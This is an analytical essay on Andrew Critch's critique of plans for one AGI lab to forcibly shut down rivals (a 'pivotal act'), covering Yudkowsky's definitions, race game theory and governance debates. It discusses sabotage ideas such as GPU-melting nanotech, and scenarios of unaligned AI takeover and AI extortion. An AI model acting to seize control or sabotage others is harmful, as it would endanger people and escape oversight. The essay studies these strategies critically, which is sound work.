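# Andrew Critch's critique of pivotal-act intentions in AI strategy

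## What a pivotal act is, and which version Critch attacked

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is a single action that decisively improves humanity's odds of surviving the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The debate concerns AGI capable enough to change the world's balance of power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the term in 2015. In the best-known version, the first team to build a safe AGI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. In April 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch attacked that version and the practice of planning for it years ahead.

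Critch trained as a mathematician and was a research fellow from 2015 to 2017 at MIRI, where the idea of a pivotal act developed. He then moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He also thought the danger from AI was real. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) had examined what existential risks AI might pose over the next century and how each of twenty-nine research directions could help address them.

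Critch published *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* on 19 April 2022 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where people discuss AI risk. Part 1 is about how planning a pivotal act affects an institution. In Part 2 he critiques the usual argument for such a plan, and in Part 3 he discusses who, if anyone, should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency. Critch suggested that readers who care most about a policy's effects start with Part 1 and those who care most about the reasoning start with Part 2, because the wrong starting point might put them off.

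### A guarded term

Yudkowsky's *Pivotal act*, an entry on the wiki site Arbital, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". He called the term "guarded", meaning that people will want to stretch it and should not. For example, when someone shows that a project matters less than its backers thought, the backers may be tempted to argue that it is still "relevant" through a longer chain of causes.

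Yudkowsky gives the example of a researcher seeking a grant. A funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers money for "AI safety", but the researcher would rather write about self-driving trucks and unemployment, because they can be sure of finishing that paper. When challenged, the researcher argues that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Every link might hold, but the paper would still be one small input among many, and Yudkowsky wanted a term that excludes such contributions.

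A harder case is an AI sealed off so tightly that it can only report whether theorems chosen in advance have proofs. It could speed up mathematics, which helps with alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its operators intend or act on good values. Yudkowsky still ruled it out, because nobody knows of a theorem where just learning that a proof exists would save the world. He added that if someone thought of one, MIRI would make building the machine its top priority.

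Yudkowsky illustrated the distinction with a deck of cards in which a few aces, standing for superintelligences, are mixed among many ordinary cards. Dealing continues until a red ace (good), a black ace (bad) or a card that stops the deal turns up. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the game continues. A card that makes the dealer 1% slower or removes an ordinary card is not. Even a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is not pivotal, though Yudkowsky granted that it is highly desirable. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of survival is worth eighty million lives in expectation, so an act can be well worth doing without being pivotal.

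Among his real-world examples, curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, both fail the same test because neither resolves the alignment problem. He gave two borderline cases, a unified world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies and a widely used gene therapy that would bring everyone up to an IQ of at least 120.

Yudkowsky's list of potential pivotal acts includes enhancing human intelligence, provided that the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than any unenhanced person alive. It also includes preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage. Designing nanotechnology counts if it leads directly to one of the other items. The example he worked out most fully is uploading. An AI that its makers have barred from modelling human minds in detail builds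 a device that scans brains and runs them as software. Its operators then run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives each of them about 27 years of thinking per calendar day. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they could check their work without hurry instead of racing the rest of the world at equal speed. Yudkowsky considers that difference large enough to make uploading a pivotal act.

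Until November 2021, the Arbital entry's definition of "pivotal" also covered disasters, such as an unaligned AI taking over the universe. This made questions like "how hard are pivotal acts?" nearly useless, since destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. Researchers had already begun to use the word only for good events, and the Arbital entry now does the same, calling bad events of the same size "existential catastrophes".

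People have not kept to this definition very well. The LessWrong writer Raemon, in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that people use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. He had heard it in discussion only since 2020, and much more often after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. He suspected that most people had picked it up from context. One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for using the time. For example, if a second project will succeed as long as humanity survives six years after AGI, then six years is enough. Raemon agreed, but said that the people he had raised this with in person seemed not to have thought about how to use the time.

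Another commenter on the same post would rather drop the term. He argued that it draws an artificial line through the range of possible actions and nudges people toward heroics, whereas engineers make a nuclear plant safe with many layers of defence. The reply was that AGI is a new kind of event with its own dynamics, and that nobody can use a general rule about complex systems to recognise an exception to it. Neither side had much evidence. Two months after his critique, Critch took the commenter's side in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), which proposed reaching safety through many acts by many institutions.

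### Why anyone wanted one, and why the example was GPUs

MIRI had argued for such an act well before the term caught on. In a fundraising statement, MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. People would need a stable period in which to work out what such a future looks like. Before that, someone would have to end the "acute risk period", when AGI might cause a catastrophe at any time, and MIRI expected that only technology developed with AGI would come soon enough to do it. MIRI therefore aimed for a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities needed for the job, because every further capability makes alignment harder. It thought AGI might come from anything between a small startup and a large multinational collaboration, and did not say that the builder had to be a private company. It also believed that no existing project met its standards of security, trustworthy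 command and attention to alignment.

The first team to build a safe AGI would have limited time to act, because its AGI does not by itself stop other projects, which still have their computers and researchers. Yudkowsky discussed this on 5 September 2021 with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, in the first of the conversations MIRI released. He sketched a best case in which only a few actors have AGI for between three months and two years. Those few could choose restraint during that window, but afterwards too many people would have code that destroys the world once somebody turns it up far enough. So the first team has to use its AGI to change the situation or, in his words, "flip the gameboard".

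Yudkowsky made the point again a few weeks after Critch's post, in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which assumes that five more actors will be able to do what the leader could two years after the leader. He wrote that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He also denied that a gentle pivotal act exists. If a pivotal act were weak enough to be safe whatever the AI's goals, he thought, people could already carry it out, and they plainly cannot. That inference treats today's politics as fixed, an assumption Critch did not make.

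Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "melt all GPUs", the graphics processing units on which developers train and run AI. In the 2021 conversation with Ngo, he described self-replicating machines, too small to see, that would spread through the open air and destroy only GPUs. He immediately added that nobody should do this, because operating in the open world would create so many complications that aligning the AI behind the machines would be needlessly hard. He had an easier act in mind.

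He chose an example he did not favour so that he could discuss how much power the job takes and, if anyone was outraged, answer, "Don't worry, I don't actually plan on doing that." He believed that every act strong enough to work lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals people can make in public without being dismissed as extreme. That included the act he did have in mind, which he left unnamed. In *AGI Ruin* he called the example a "mild overestimate" of the power required.

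### The part Critch attacked

Critch's target is narrower than the definition. He opposed using AGI "to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects in the world", and building or maintaining an institution for that purpose. By "forcibly" he meant methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The four he listed were cyber sabotage, physical sabotage of hardware, AI-generated mass media campaigns, and threats that pressure competitors into closing. None of them has to injure anyone. The media campaign is the least obvious case of force, since it might lead a court or regulator to close a company lawfully, but Critch included it as "social sabotage".

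Only one act on Yudkowsky's list, preventing hostile superintelligences, clearly invites this treatment, and even for that one he did not specify a method. The definition of a pivotal act does not require force, a company's involvement, or unilateral action.

A team could plan for years to upload fifty researchers and run them at high speed without intending to break into a rival's systems or threaten anyone, so Critch's arguments about forcible shutdown would not apply to it as they stand. His April post therefore does not make a general case against pivotal acts, although its title can suggest one and his sequel describes it as a critique of planning any "single, large world-changing act". That description would cover uploading, but he would need to extend his April arguments to address it. The argument most likely to extend is his worry about racing, since competitors might well fear a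 laboratory that can do a century of research in a week.

The exemption may also matter less in practice. Even after the fifty researchers solve alignment, someone still has to persuade, outpace, defend against or stop the next careless team. Peaceful acts may also be harder to carry out. When Ngo proposed, as a pivotal act, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can, Yudkowsky objected that it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, both of which he thought more dangerous than engineering tiny machines. (His uploading example avoids the second problem by assuming that the AI builds the scanner without simulating whole human brains.) If Yudkowsky was right about the difficulty, a team short of time would find sabotage easier, and Critch's critique, though narrow, would apply to many of the plans people might actually try.

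An act can also be forcible by Critch's account without being pivotal by Arbital's. An attack that sets every rival back by a year is one example, because on Arbital's terms it only causes a delay. A team that planned such an attack would take on whatever harm comes with hostile intentions without achieving a pivotal act.

Critch expected readers to suspect that he had invented the view he was attacking, so he addressed the question in the post. He reported hearing the argument for shutdown "repeatedly from dozens of people" in and around the effective altruism community, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and the overlapping rationality community around LessWrong. At least a dozen were serious, and when pressed they said that of course AGI labs should shut down other labs by force, because otherwise it would not happen. More people made jokes that were hard to distinguish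 from serious proposals, such as that some lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI, and took them back when he asked. He wanted less of this joking because it could badly frighten outsiders who missed the exaggeration.

Critch named none of these people, and his numbers come from his recollection of conversations. They are enough to show that the view existed, but they are weak evidence of how common it was. He did not think it was a majority opinion in either community, and he wrote that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold it.

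Yudkowsky, whom the post does not mention, fits neither of Critch's groups well. Like the people who joked about melting factories, he readily disowned his own example, melting GPUs. But he seriously believed that some act of that size was needed, and anyone reassured by his denial still would not have known what act he had in mind instead.

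## How planning a forcible shutdown could do harm before it happens

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch lists five ways in which preparing a forcible shutdown could backfire years before anyone attempts one. Three come from the kind of people a laboratory would have to hire, and two from how its competitors would react. In the sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he wrote more explicitly that these side effects might outweigh the act's benefit or prevent the act altogether.

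### Trouble inside the laboratory

A laboratory that plans to attack its competitors needs staff who will take part, or at least tolerate it. Critch expects such people to distrust other organisations and to be bad at collaborating with them in good faith. He expects those organisations to notice, and the laboratory to lose partners and supporters. Everyday coldness would be enough to cause this, even if nobody outside knew about the plan. This prediction holds only if people who would attack a competitor in an emergency are also hostile the rest of the time, and Critch gives no evidence that they are. Armies recruit people who are prepared to fight, and many soldiers get on well with foreign colleagues. But a private company planning something illegal probably has fewer people to choose from, and might mostly attract those who already think badly of its competitors.

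As the team grows, its members could start to view each other with the same suspicion. A dozen friends may all feel united against the world, but a few hundred employees do not all know each other, and people keep moving to and from other institutions. When a new hire disagrees with the house view, colleagues may see them as an outsider who will defect from the plan. In the sequel, Critch adds a chief executive's worry that an employee who would break into another company for the greater good might also slip out with a thumb drive and use the AGI against their own employer.

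This distrust depends on many employees knowing the plan. If the leaders kept the plan to themselves, they would find hiring easier and avoid most of the friction. But the other employees would then learn only at the last moment what they had been building, and some whom the leaders needed might refuse to continue.

Critch's remaining worry about the team itself is that it will act rashly. If it gets hold of a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to "finally make a difference" before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves, and they may do something that increases the risk of extinction. This requires the team to succeed technically, believe that time is short, and have no one who can stop it. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, shares the fear of haste but draws nearly the opposite lesson. In the comments on the sequel, he argued that disaster is much more likely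 if people rush into such a plan at the last minute than if they have spent decades thinking about it. Both could be right, since years of preparation might give a team better judgement about when to act and also make it more eager to do so.

### What rivals would do if they found out

The other two effects, racing and fear, occur only if outsiders learn of the plan. Critch points to "staff turnover and other channels" as ways it could leak. Turnover is plausible because employees who object to the plan are the most likely to leave and have the most reason to talk about it at their next job.

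Critch expects competitors to treat AGI as a winner-takes-all contest once they know that one developer plans to shut the others down. A company that loses an ordinary race loses customers, but the losers of this one would also lose their influence over the future and the chance to try their own theories of how to make AI safe. Critch thinks this will make competitors more desperate and more willing to take risks.

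Rivals may also fear for their safety. A laboratory that would send machines to destroy a competitor's hardware might hurt the people working nearby, even unintentionally. In the sequel, Critch adds that rivals would worry about the laboratory destroying the world by mistake, and would hurry to carry out their own version of the act first. So even a rival with no interest in money or power could have a reason to race.

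For any of this to happen, competitors have to know about the plan and believe that the laboratory is serious and might succeed, and going faster has to be their best response. A frightened company could instead improve its security, call the police or lobby for regulation, which might slow everyone down. Critch does not say why it would go faster instead. Perhaps the most likely reason is that by the time an attack looks imminent, only a company with its own AGI could hope to stop it.

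### A game with two laboratories

The Effective Altruism Forum user yefreitor examined the racing effect with a simple game in *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*. Two equally capable laboratories each choose to race towards AGI or hold back. The post leaves the payoffs as free parameters, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

Both laboratories value a catastrophe at −1 and both holding back at 0. Each values building the first safe AGI at 1 and seeing its rival build it at 0.2. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so a safe outcome is worth 0.6 to each on average. Any AGI carries a 60% risk of catastrophe.

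Suppose first that whoever succeeds immediately stops all other projects. The world then faces only one 60% risk, even if both laboratories race. Against a rival that races, racing is worth 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.36, while holding back is worth 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.52. Against a rival that holds back, racing is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 = −0.2 and holding back is worth 0. Each laboratory therefore does best by copying the other. Both would rather hold back together than race, but a laboratory that expects its rival to race should race too. This gives the rival the same reason to race, so both end up racing because each expects the other to.

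Now suppose the winner doesn't stop anyone. If both sides race, each runs a separate risk, so the chance that both AGIs are safe is only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Racing against a rival who also races is now worth 0.16 × 0.6 − 0.84 = −0.744, which is worse than the −0.52 from holding back. Holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does.

| What the winner does | Own choice | Rival races | Rival holds back |
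|---|---|---|---|
| Stops all other projects | Race | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Stops all other projects | Hold back | −0.52 | 0 |
| Stops nobody | Race | −0.744 | −0.20 |
| Stops nobody | Hold back | −0.52 | 0 |

So the prospect of a shutdown strengthens the motive to race, as Critch feared, but it also makes a race less deadly. If both laboratories race anyway, a shutdown by the first to succeed cuts the chance of catastrophe from 84% to 60%. How much each effect matters depends on whether the laboratories could still choose not to race. Yudkowsky would presumably care more about the reduced danger, because he expected several other actors to catch up with the leader within two years.

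This result depends heavily on the 60% figure. If the risk from each AGI were below 50%, a laboratory would race even against a rival that held back. Below 25%, both would race whether or not the winner planned to stop the other. At 20%, for example, the prospect of a shutdown would not change either laboratory's choice, and the shutdown itself would cut the chance of catastrophe from 36% to 20%. Each laboratory acts on its own estimate of the risk, so Critch's racing argument is strongest for developers who already think AGI is very dangerous. Developers who think it fairly safe have enough reason to race even without the prospect of a shutdown.

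In the game, fear for property and safety lowers the value of losing. Suppose a rival's victory would mean a break-in and perhaps injuries, so a laboratory values that outcome at −0.5 instead of 0.2. In the version with a shutdown, the advantage of racing rather than holding back when the rival races then rises from 0.16 to 0.30. The advantage would disappear if the laboratory were just as happy for its rival to win.

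### When a bigger catastrophe does not deter anyone

In the shutdown version, the severity of a catastrophe doesn't affect how a laboratory should respond to a racing rival. The laboratory faces the same 60% risk whether or not it races, so racing would still score 0.16 higher even if extinction were valued at −100 instead of −1.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a general version of this result. Two players wait for the right moment to deploy an AGI of value V. Deploying it costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, each player loses D, including the one that waited. If it is safe, the follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest. The payoffs are:

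- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term for ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), whatever the value of D. But the leader's expected value from deploying is positive only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region", because players there deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

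Suppose a follower's share is zero, the deployment cost is 10, the chance of safety is 40% and the ruin cost is 100. A player would rather lead than follow once the AGI is worth 25, but deployment has a positive expected value only once the AGI is worth more than 175. If the ruin cost is 1,000, the first threshold stays at 25 and the second rises to 1,525. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which players deploy despite expecting a net loss.

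Tan's extension to unequal beliefs comes closest to describing the people Critch was criticising. A player who thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals the ruin cost multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities. With a ruin cost of 100, a player who puts its own chance of safety at 45% and its rival's at 40% would deploy once the AGI is worth about 11. At a ruin cost of 200 the threshold falls to zero, and the player would deploy an AGI with no economic value just to keep the rival from going first. Two laboratories can easily each believe that their own AGI is the safer one. Tan finds similar reasoning in the public statements of the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have justified joining the race on the grounds that they are more careful or have better aims,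 an argument that doesn't depend on a plan for forcible shutdown.

The model assumes that the game ends when one player deploys, so a second AGI never adds further risk. This assumption favours Critch, and it is reasonable if the winner dominates or shuts down everyone else. Otherwise, holding back lowers the total danger, the ruin term no longer cancels, and the prospect of a worse catastrophe deters players from deploying.

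Tan also assumes that the race has begun. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose beforehand whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint is stable when the cost of misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two results are compatible, much like the two stable outcomes in yefreitor's game. Laboratories that trust each other at the start can keep holding back, but once they expect a race, the size of the danger no longer helps restrain them. If Critch is right that a leaked plan destroys that trust, a leak does the most damage early on.

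One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. As the follower's share approaches half, the threshold for preferring to lead rises without limit. In principle, a laboratory could plan a shutdown and still calm its rivals by promising them an equal part of the gains. This would work only if the rivals believed the promise, even though the laboratory was preparing to break into their data centres.

States may need even less provocation than companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the mere possibility of one country gaining dominance through superintelligence could set off a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other. The paper adds that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. This complicates Critch's argument about intentions,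 because if rivals fear a leading laboratory for what its AGI could do, giving up the plan for a forcible shutdown may not reassure them much.

### What laboratories have said and feared

Evidence about real laboratories supports parts of Critch's account, though none of it involves a laboratory known to have planned a shutdown. In 2022 members of DeepMind's alignment team published their opinions of the arguments in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. A reader asked whether they rejected pivotal acts because they thought them unnecessary or because they disliked the consequences of thinking that way. The answer was mainly that they thought them unnecessary. Most of the team thought humanity was unlikely to need a sudden, decisive action by a small group. They also objected to the framing, partly for the reasons in Critch's post. This fits his impression that the leading laboratories did not hold the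 view he was attacking, although a team of safety researchers cannot speak for the company's management.

Emails between OpenAI's founders, made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, give a better idea of how rivals think about one another. In 2016, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes another line, that there is a "very low probability of a good future" unless someone slows down DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis.

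By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would control a planned for-profit arm. OpenAI has since written that Musk wanted majority equity and full control. On 20 September Ilya Sutskever emailed Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another co-founder. The email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection drawn from court cases, and in *OpenAI Email Archives*. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern that Hassabis might create one, so they thought it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

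Musk called the email "the final straw". He left, and in 2023 he started a competitor, xAI. Altman was still describing the dispute in court in May 2026. He testified that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, Musk suggested it might pass to his children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

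These emails show fear of a rival's supposed aims, but not that DeepMind had declared any plan to dominate the world or shut anyone down. They make it easier to believe that fear can lead to desperation, since one of the most important people in the industry was plainly distressed by the thought of a particular competitor winning. They also show this kind of distrust dividing a founding team, although the team quarrelled about control of the company, not about attacking others. But if rivals suspect each other this strongly without a leaked plan, a leaked plan would only add to existing suspicions. Critch would need to show how much it would add, and we can't determine that from the emails.

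### Would the AGI correct its makers?

A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* thought that a laboratory's early attitude toward a forcible shutdown hardly matters. If the laboratory builds an aligned AGI that acts on its own good values, the AGI will choose a unilateral act or a cooperative process, whichever is better. If the aligned AGI is instead a tool that follows instructions, its operators will ask it what to do. In either case, the commenter argued, the AGI would talk the laboratory out of a bad shutdown and into a good one, whatever the laboratory wanted beforehand. Since rivals can foresee this, the commenter did not expect the original plan to affect the race either.

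Another commenter replied that people might agree not to build autonomous AGI until they had solved alignment, in which case there would be no such adviser to consult. The objector accepted this but thought an all-out technical effort on alignment had a much better chance.

A larger problem with the objection is that it covers only what a laboratory does after it has an aligned AGI, and most of the effects Critch describes come earlier. Good advice from the AGI would come too late for partners who left years before, and the prospect of it will not reassure rivals who doubt that the AGI will be aligned or who suspect that it will recommend destroying their hardware. If "aligned" means that the AI reliably does what its operators intend, it may also simply help them get what they want, and if they badly want to stay in control, its advice will reflect that. The objection works best against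 the worry about rash behaviour, because a team with a trustworthy adviser has less reason to act on impulse.

### The cost of making the idea taboo

Bensinger welcomed Critch's interest in cooperative routes to safety but objected that Critch was encouraging people to shun the concept of a pivotal act and anyone who spoke well of it. If there were a 10% chance that humanity needed such an act, a stigma might slightly improve the odds in the more likely case where it didn't, while leaving people unprepared in the case where it did. Bensinger thought that most of humanity's hope lay in someone carrying out a pivotal act. He thought that if anything saved the future, there was about a 2–5% chance it would be a cooperative process. He still offered to encourage people to take such processes seriously if Critch and others would do the same for pivotal acts.

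If there is a 10% chance that a pivotal act is needed, as in his hypothetical, preparing for one improves the overall odds of survival only if it raises them when an act is needed by more than nine times as much as it lowers them when one isn't. That is possible if humanity is otherwise almost certain to die in the first case and the harm in the second is small. Critch thinks the harm is considerable, but neither he nor Bensinger measured it.

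A commenter who gave planned pivotal acts about the same 2–5% doubted that there was much stigma on LessWrong. In his experience, people there were more likely to dismiss gentler proposals as unworkable. Critch's five effects also come from an AGI developer that intends to carry out a pivotal act, not from scholars analysing one. Someone can study the option for years without hiring anyone willing to sabotage a competitor. The distinction is less clear in practice, because Critch's sequel also describes such developers as thinking like "villains", which a researcher who wanted to discuss the subject openly could reasonably take as a warning.

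Some people who favour pivotal acts have conceded part of Critch's point. In the discussion of *AGI Ruin*, a reader worried that talk of burning GPUs would encourage a race, since anyone who failed to build AGI first could expect to lose their hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea. He preferred a norm that good people who happen to end up with an AI capable of one should take the opportunity. Bensinger wanted AGI developers to plan for the possibility earlier and more seriously than that.

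Under Alexander's norm, a laboratory would not have to recruit people for an attack. The norm would not necessarily remove the racing and fear, because Critch's sequel covers institutions "aiming or willing" to carry out a pivotal act, and rivals would learn from a widely known norm which laboratories were willing. Alexander did not expect good people to race, since each should be equally happy for another to get there first. In yefreitor's game, that would make a rival's victory worth as much as one's own, so laboratories would gain nothing by racing. But they would have to agree on who the good people are. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever did not trust even Musk with that much control, though he was their co-founder and shared their fear of an AGI dictatorship.

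## Whether one lab's safe AI implies shutting down the rest

A laboratory could admit that planning a forcible shutdown does harm and still believe it had no alternative. Part 2 of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* takes on the argument for that belief, which Critch sets out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully with human values.
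2. If the first group to develop AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to keep running, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group, once it believes it can safely give its AGI instructions, should use it to destroy the other groups' hardware, for example with nanotechnology that targets GPUs or drones carrying small electromagnetic-pulse charges.

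Critch accepts both premises, except that in the second he would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". He rejects the conclusion.

### The missing premise

The change of wording matters because "allows" is ambiguous. If it means that the first group doesn't stop the other projects itself, the second premise is that the group's inaction leads to extinction, which assumes that nobody else will step in. If it means that nobody stops them, the premise implies only that somebody must. Critch's wording has the latter meaning. If governments closed every other AGI project a week after the first group succeeded, both premises as Critch words them could still be true, and the group would have no reason to destroy anything.

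So the argument also needs the premise that nobody else can and will stop the other projects in time by other means. Ability alone isn't enough, since a government that could close a data centre tomorrow is no help if it doesn't believe in the danger. The premise also has to rule out peaceful steps by the group itself, such as buying its rivals.

Critch disputes this premise, arguing that one company need not do all the work or make all the judgement calls. He expects a company to develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can show these to "neutral-but-influential outsiders" who had not believed that such things were possible or worrying, and they can then help bring in regulation. He doesn't want to leave the work entirely to governments, and he expects technology companies to contribute advice and infrastructure.

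He says there are "many viable options" for regulating AI in this way, but he doesn't describe them in the post, and one commenter asked for a follow-up post that does. He has shown that the conclusion doesn't follow from the two stated premises, but he has done much less to show that the missing premise is false.

### Fallacy or pessimism

Critch calls the argument a fallacy because it assumes that the AGI company has to do everything itself. A commenter thought this misdescribed the people who make the argument. The commenter wrote that nearly everyone who talks about pivotal acts imagines a world like the present one, in which they worry about extinction and most organisations don't. The commenter argued that telling them this is a job for the United Nations is useless if they can't make the United Nations care: "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." On this view, defenders of forcible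 shutdown have considered outside help and don't expect it. The commenter did agree with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action is harmful.

Soares (2022), a prominent defender who then led MIRI, states the missing premise openly in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*. He wrote that a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration would ideally steer the arrival of AGI, but argued that because none exists, preventing a catastrophe "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". He thought a single global AGI project was unattainable, but that more modest coordination might well succeed.

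Another commenter on Critch's post suspected that most defenders would give a pivotal act a low chance of success and regulation an even lower one. This makes the missing premise easier to believe, because it no longer has to be certain. If a laboratory gives regulation a 5% chance of stopping the other projects in time, and its own attack a 10% chance of succeeding without causing a catastrophe, it has a reason to prefer the attack. But it needs to defend both estimates, and pessimism about governments supports only the first. Preparing the attack may also make regulation less likely to work, if the plan leaks and starts the racing and fear that Critch predicts.

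Critch is right that the argument is invalid as he heard it. Most of the logical problem disappears once its defenders add the missing premise and assume that the group should do whatever gives humanity the best chance of survival. The remaining dispute is about what governments and other institutions will do, how quickly, and what evidence would persuade them to act. It is fair to call the argument a fallacy when someone makes it without ever considering outside help, but not when it comes from someone like Soares, who has considered such help and is pessimistic about it.

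A third commenter proposed treating the choice as a trade-off. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in their basement would need no political ability, and someone who already ruled the world would need no technical ability. Since neither is plausible, any realistic plan needs some of each. The commenter added that a shock doesn't make political actors smarter but may change their priorities, which helps people who have prepared. Someone who had met everyone at the US drug regulator before COVID-19, and had vaccine factories and trial designs ready, could have won approval much faster. This at least begins to answer the complaint about plans, since people can draft rules and get to know regulators before a crisis.

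### Whether a safe leader could protect everyone

Critch may have conceded too much by accepting the second premise. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why other projects would be so dangerous if the first AGI were safe. That AGI could defend people directly, for instance by supplying vaccines against new viruses. It could deter attacks by threatening to shut down any AI that tries to harm many people, which arguably breaks fewer norms than shutting down every project in advance. It could also help rivals trust each other and compromise. The leader's research and market advantages might let it grow faster than its rivals without force.

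One worry is extortion. An AI that doesn't care about people could threaten to kill them unless the safe AI gave way. The commenter replied that the safe AI could commit itself in advance to severe retaliation, or be known never to give in. But they conceded that attack is often easier than defence, and that a careful developer might lose its lead because safety takes time and money that less cautious projects would spend on growth. They later marked the original challenge as one they no longer endorsed.

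Deterrence has two further problems. First, a laboratory that threatens to shut down dangerous AIs needs much the same weapons as one that plans to strike first, so its rivals may not believe that it will wait. Second, deterrence fails against an AI whose first attack would leave nobody able to respond. Direct defence avoids both problems, but it has to work against every serious attack, including kinds that nobody has foreseen. Yudkowsky denies that any act weak enough to be safe would suffice, so he would hardly expect such a defence to hold. If it did hold, nobody would need to close the other projects, by force or by law.

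### How much time outsiders would have

Even people who expect governments to act eventually may doubt that they will act in time. In the comments on Soares's essay, Bensinger compared AI research with Go, where AI went from being unable to beat any human professional in a single standard game to being unbeatable by humans in less than a year. He expected a similarly short period between AI that matches top scientists in reasoning about the physical world and AI that no scientist can match. It might last five years instead of one, but most hopes for governance seemed to him to need about fifty, with many smaller disasters for governments to learn from. He still thought humanity could survive if the period lasted only one or five years, but not by spending decades building consensus.

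Another commenter thought fifty years was too pessimistic and cited arms control treaties. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968, and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union also signed their first agreements limiting nuclear arms that year, about twelve years after strategists worked out the main ideas of deterrence. New START, a later nuclear treaty, took about two years. The commenter concluded that states can agree on arms control with monitoring and verification in under five years.

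These examples show that fifty years is not a minimum, but they understate how long an AI agreement would take. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. New START replaced a treaty that had taken nine years to negotiate. Diplomats also knew what missiles were and roughly how to count them, whereas officials would have to decide what counts as a dangerous AI project while the technology changed. Five years may be enough if governments have already accepted the danger, but one year almost certainly isn't unless they have most of an agreement ready.

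### What demonstrations achieved in 2026

Events in 2026 give some idea of whether developers can persuade outsiders as Critch expected, though there is no sign that his post caused any of them. The closest match to his description came in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

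Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that it had been hard to convince most policymakers and companies that AI needed more than a hands-off approach, but that the evidence of its power and risks was now "undeniable". He said many policymakers had become more open to action, and other AI companies were adopting positions that Anthropic had long argued for. Amodei is not a neutral judge of how much his own company's model mattered. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

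The new openness had produced little binding law by then. Amodei welcomed an executive order from the Trump administration as an incremental step towards a greater role for government, but he also wanted mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. California and New York had passed AI transparency laws in 2025, before Mythos Preview, but disclosure alone doesn't stop a dangerous project.

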